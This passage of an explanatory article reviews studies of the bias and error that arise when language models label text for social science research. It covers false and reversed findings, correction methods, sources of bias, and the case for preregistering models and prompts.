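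The researchers then had ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 apply 19 of the codes, with a definition and four worked examples for each. They also trained small statistical models on the sociologists' codes. On 200 interviews held back for testing, ChatGPT was right 91 percent of the time and the small models 97 percent. Both figures overstate how well the models did, because each code was absent from most answers. A stricter measure, the F1 score, combines the share of a model's codes that were right with the share of the sociologists' codes that the model found. It averaged 0.54 for the small models, 0.41 for ChatGPT and less than 0.30 for both versions of Llama 2.

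The language models applied most codes too often, and overused some far more than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, and about three times as often in ChatGPT's.

The language models' errors also varied with who was speaking. Ashwin and colleagues tested whether each model's errors were related to speakers' characteristics, such as refugee status, sex, education, income and history of trauma. They found a relationship for many of the 19 codes when language models did the labelling, but for only one code with the small models, about what chance would produce.

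These errors changed the findings. The sociologists' codes showed refugees voicing low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. ChatGPT's codes showed no significant difference, and the estimated difference was in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents had low educational ambitions more often when their eldest child was a boy. The sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this, and the small models, applied to the full set of interviews, gave weak evidence of the opposite.

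The small models had an obvious advantage, since they learned from nearly 600 interviews how these sociologists coded these families. ChatGPT had four examples per code and otherwise relied on what it had learned elsewhere, which Ashwin and colleagues compare to preconceptions. They argue that researchers need expert codes anyway to check a language model for bias, and might as well train a small model on them. That is reasonable for a large project with a fixed set of codes. But a small model will also copy any bias in the experts' coding, and comparing its codes with those of the same experts can't reveal that bias.

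### Whether newer models do better

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now very old, but newer models can also reverse a finding. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested generative models, including GPT-5.5, on three datasets that people had already labelled. One contained tweets by American legislators, labelled as civil or uncivil. According to the human labels, Republicans were uncivil less often than Democrats. All ten combinations of model and prompt gave the opposite result, and eight of these results were statistically significant. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, came close to the human result after the researchers trained it on the human labels.

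This was the worst of the three cases. In another, where the task was to find political threats in articles, GPT-5.5 nearly matched the human estimate of the trend over time. In the third, on campaign advertisements, the best models matched the human estimate and others exaggerated it. A researcher without human labels couldn't have known which case applied. The human coders may not have been neutral between the parties either. RoBERTa's agreement with them doesn't show that they were, because RoBERTa was trained on their labels.

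Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, repeated two published studies with eight models. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils, whose essays human graders had scored. The programme's effect on social studies essays was 0.44 with the human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. Random scoring errors would also shrink the effect, so the smaller estimates aren't evidence that the models were biased against pupils in the programme. The model that agreed most with the graders on scores did not give the estimate closest to theirs.

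The second study found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often in connection with good economic news than with bad. Using labels from two of the eight models reversed that finding.

Research on interviews also gives mixed results. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) reports that models coding interviews with survivors of gun violence left out up to 65 percent of some survivors' experiences, and attributes this to both bias and misguided safety restrictions. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that models changed the themes of life stories when they summarised them. It advises against using the summaries to compare experiences across racial groups or to study men's emotions, but many of the changes were small enough that some models may still be useful.

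### How often conclusions change

A handful of reanalyses can't show how common the problem is. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to measure it in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. For each task, they divided the texts into pairs of groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets that mention Trump and tweets that don't. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was significantly more common in one group, once with human labels and again with each model's labels.

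A model's labels can lead to four kinds of error. The examples in this table are invented, and the rates are for the strongest and weakest models in the study.

| Error | Example | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Posts about Muslim and Christian politicians are equally hostile, but the labels show more hostility to Muslims | 26% | 26% |
| Missed effect | Disabled patients describe dismissive doctors more often than other patients do, but the labels show no significant difference | 32% | 59% |
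| Reversed sign | Female politicians receive more abuse than male ones, but the labels show that men receive more | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong magnitude | Migrants mention loneliness 10 points more often than other people, but the labels show a gap of 4 points | Off by 41% on average | Off by 77% on average |

The false-positive rate is the share of hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels for which the model's labels showed one. The next two rates are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show a difference. The headline figure gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight:

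risk of a wrong conclusion = ½ × [false positives + (missed effects + reversed signs)]

For GPT-4o, this is ½ × (26 + 32 + 4), or 31 percent. For the smallest models it is about 50 percent, hardly better than the 53 percent that Baumann and colleagues got from random labels. It doesn't include wrong magnitudes, although they are the most common problem. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real effect with the right sign, the estimate was within 10 percent of the true size only 2.7 percent of the time.

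The smallest model produced no more false positives than the strongest because its labels were so noisy that analyses using them often found no effect. So a low false-positive rate alone is weak evidence that the labels are good.

The risk of wrong conclusions varied greatly by task, from as low as 5 percent for recognising humour to above 65 percent for some models on political ideology, factual accuracy and the framing of issues. On an essay-classification task, some combinations of model and prompt labelled accurately, with an F1 score of 0.93, but still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

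Baumann and colleagues used a regression to predict which conclusions would be wrong, and found that the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was accounted for about 0.1 percent of the variation that the regression explained, while the task accounted for 21 percent. All the factors together explained only 15 percent of the total variation, so most of the errors remained unpredictable.

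Rewording a prompt could still change an individual result, though not in a predictable direction. By choosing among the study's models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference. For 68 percent of the hypotheses with a real difference, some combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

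### What the 31 percent figure leaves out

The figure gives small changes the same weight as large ones. If a result has a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's labels, it loses significance and counts as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence has barely changed. The error rate was close to 70 percent for results near the significance threshold, but it remained high for results far from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem.

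About half the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword rather than by information such as an author's sex or party. These comparisons were plausible, but a social scientist would not necessarily have chosen them. The models also had to answer in 20 tokens or fewer, which left almost no room to reason before choosing a label. Models from 2026 that reason first might do better, although the test on legislators' tweets is a reason for caution.

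The figure is also calculated as if the human labels were correct, whereas Nakamura and colleagues think a mismatch often reflects ambiguity. On their clearer tasks, the models' average agreement with a human coder was about 0.89 when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 0.66 when they didn't. On this view, some of the conclusions counted as wrong are defensible readings of unclear texts.

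Baumann and colleagues partly anticipated this objection and generally removed texts that people had labelled differently. But many of their tasks had only one human label per text, so they couldn't check those texts for disagreement. Removing contested texts also makes a dataset easier to label than the material most researchers work with, which could make the risk look lower than it is.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether human disagreement predicts problems with AI labelling. Baumann and colleagues found no significant link between how well people agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions. However, they compared whole tasks, after removing much of the disagreement, whereas Nakamura and colleagues compared texts within a task. A model can have the most difficulty with texts people disagree about and still lead to a wrong conclusion on a task where people agree,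 if its few errors fall mainly in one group.

### How well corrections work

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels to reduce the risk of wrong findings. Replacing some of a model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30 to 38 percent. Statistical corrections based on a sample of human labels lowered it to about the intended 5 percent in the best case, but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

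Ignoring the model and analysing only 100 human labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10 percent. That rate is low largely because a small sample seldom shows a significant difference, real or not. With 50 texts from each of two groups, a study would miss a true difference between rates of 20 and 30 percent about four times in five. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20 percent, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

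That result seems to contradict the theory behind the corrections, under which a good model should add precision. Whether precision improves depends on how good the model is. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera measured this on the legislators' tweets by treating only a tenth of them as human-labelled. The table shows the width of the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the parties.

| Method | Width of interval |
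|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 25 points |
| Human labels plus the worst model, corrected | 46 points |
| Human labels plus the best single model, corrected | 30 points |
| Human labels for every tweet | 8 points |

The correction removed the false party gap in every case, but even with the best single model, the estimate was less precise than one based on the human labels alone. The worst model mislabelled 48 percent of the tweets. Combining three open models gave an interval about as narrow as using human labels alone, so the models added little precision. The researchers also used human labels for a separate half of the tweets to decide how much weight to give each model.

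A trained RoBERTa model did better. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend correcting its labels in the same way when researchers can obtain a large set of human labels, and using a combination of generative models when human labels are scarce. Researchers can check in advance whether a model is worth using by using the human-labelled sample to compare the expected width of the interval with and without the model.

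### Separating training-data bias from other errors

A label can be wrong for at least three reasons. The model may have learned a skewed association, the text or instructions may be ambiguous, or the result may depend on an arbitrary choice of model, prompt or setting. Clearer instructions can reduce ambiguity, and repeated runs can expose the effects of arbitrary choices, but neither will necessarily remove a learned association.

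In the Rohingya study, errors varied with the speaker, as they would if training-data bias were the cause, but the study can't show that it was. Refugees may have spoken about different things from hosts, or in ways that were harder to code. The models read machine translations into English, and interviews conducted in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali, so refugees' answers may have lost more of their meaning. The prompts may also have encouraged the models to apply codes too often. In the prompts for religious aspirations and for high and low ability, two of the four examples had the code, although many codes were rare in the interviews.

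The small models' success counts against some of these explanations. They reproduced the sociologists' codes without the same pattern of errors, so the interviews must have contained enough information to assign those codes. But the models could also have learned the sociologists' own habits, including ways of resolving ambiguous answers that the written definitions didn't mention.

Baumann and colleagues provide even less evidence about the source of the errors, and they did not trace any of them to training data. By varying models and prompts, they showed that arbitrary choices matter. For several models and tasks, they also found more wrong conclusions than random mistakes would cause at the same level of accuracy, so those errors were systematic. But a systematic error may have nothing to do with a social group. For example, a model might consistently mislabel tweets that contain a certain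 keyword.

Tests that change only the speaker's apparent identity give much clearer evidence of social bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models label texts that differed only in a name or in dialect. Eighteen of the models labelled messages in African American English toxic more often than the same messages in standard English, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Ambiguity or an arbitrary setting would not easily explain why nearly every model erred in the same direction. The results are consistent with the skew in web text, but human judgements used in post-training could also produce them.

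The effects of names were usually much smaller. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the gap averaged only 1.2 points and was statistically significant for one model. A gap that small would rarely change a finding except in a very large study. It would also be almost impossible to detect with an ordinary validation sample. If a model mislabelled one text in ten, researchers would need roughly 10,000 human-labelled texts in each group to detect the gap reliably.

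Another way to look for learned associations is to ask a model what a concept means. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to explain toxicity in their own words, then compared the explanations with the definitions behind six datasets. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets). Better instructions or examples corrected only 35 percent of the models' initial errors. So models seem to use their own concept of toxicity when labelling, though the test can't show whether that concept came from web text or later training.

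Comparing errors across models can help to distinguish errors caused by a model's learned outlook from those caused by ambiguous text. The five best combinations of generative model and prompt all mislabelled the same 298 of the legislators' tweets. RoBERTa labelled 182 of these correctly, so most of them followed a pattern that a model could learn from the human coders' labels. In the study of political threats, all five combinations mislabelled 44 articles that the coders had marked "unclear", and RoBERTa labelled only one of these correctly. This suggests that the articles were ambiguous, although RoBERTa also had few "unclear" examples to learn from.

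### Preregistration and reporting

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their hypotheses, statistical tests, prompts, settings and rules for choosing a model before labelling begins. They recommend that researchers then report every combination they tried and release both the human and the model labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would also have researchers report the exact model version, the date of access, the full codebook and the number of repeated runs. They also recommend models with downloadable weights, which researchers can save and reuse.

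Researchers should also avoid changing models during a project. As *Two Wrongs, No Right* points out, models err in different directions, so a switch could reverse a conclusion even if the analysis stayed the same. A lenient model can make an online community look safer than it is, and one that favours neutral labels can make public opinion look less polarised.

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the model that gives the result they want, but it doesn't correct the errors of the model they registered. Registering several models and reporting all their results is better, because it shows when a finding depends on the choice of model. But several models can make the same error, as the test on legislators' tweets suggests.
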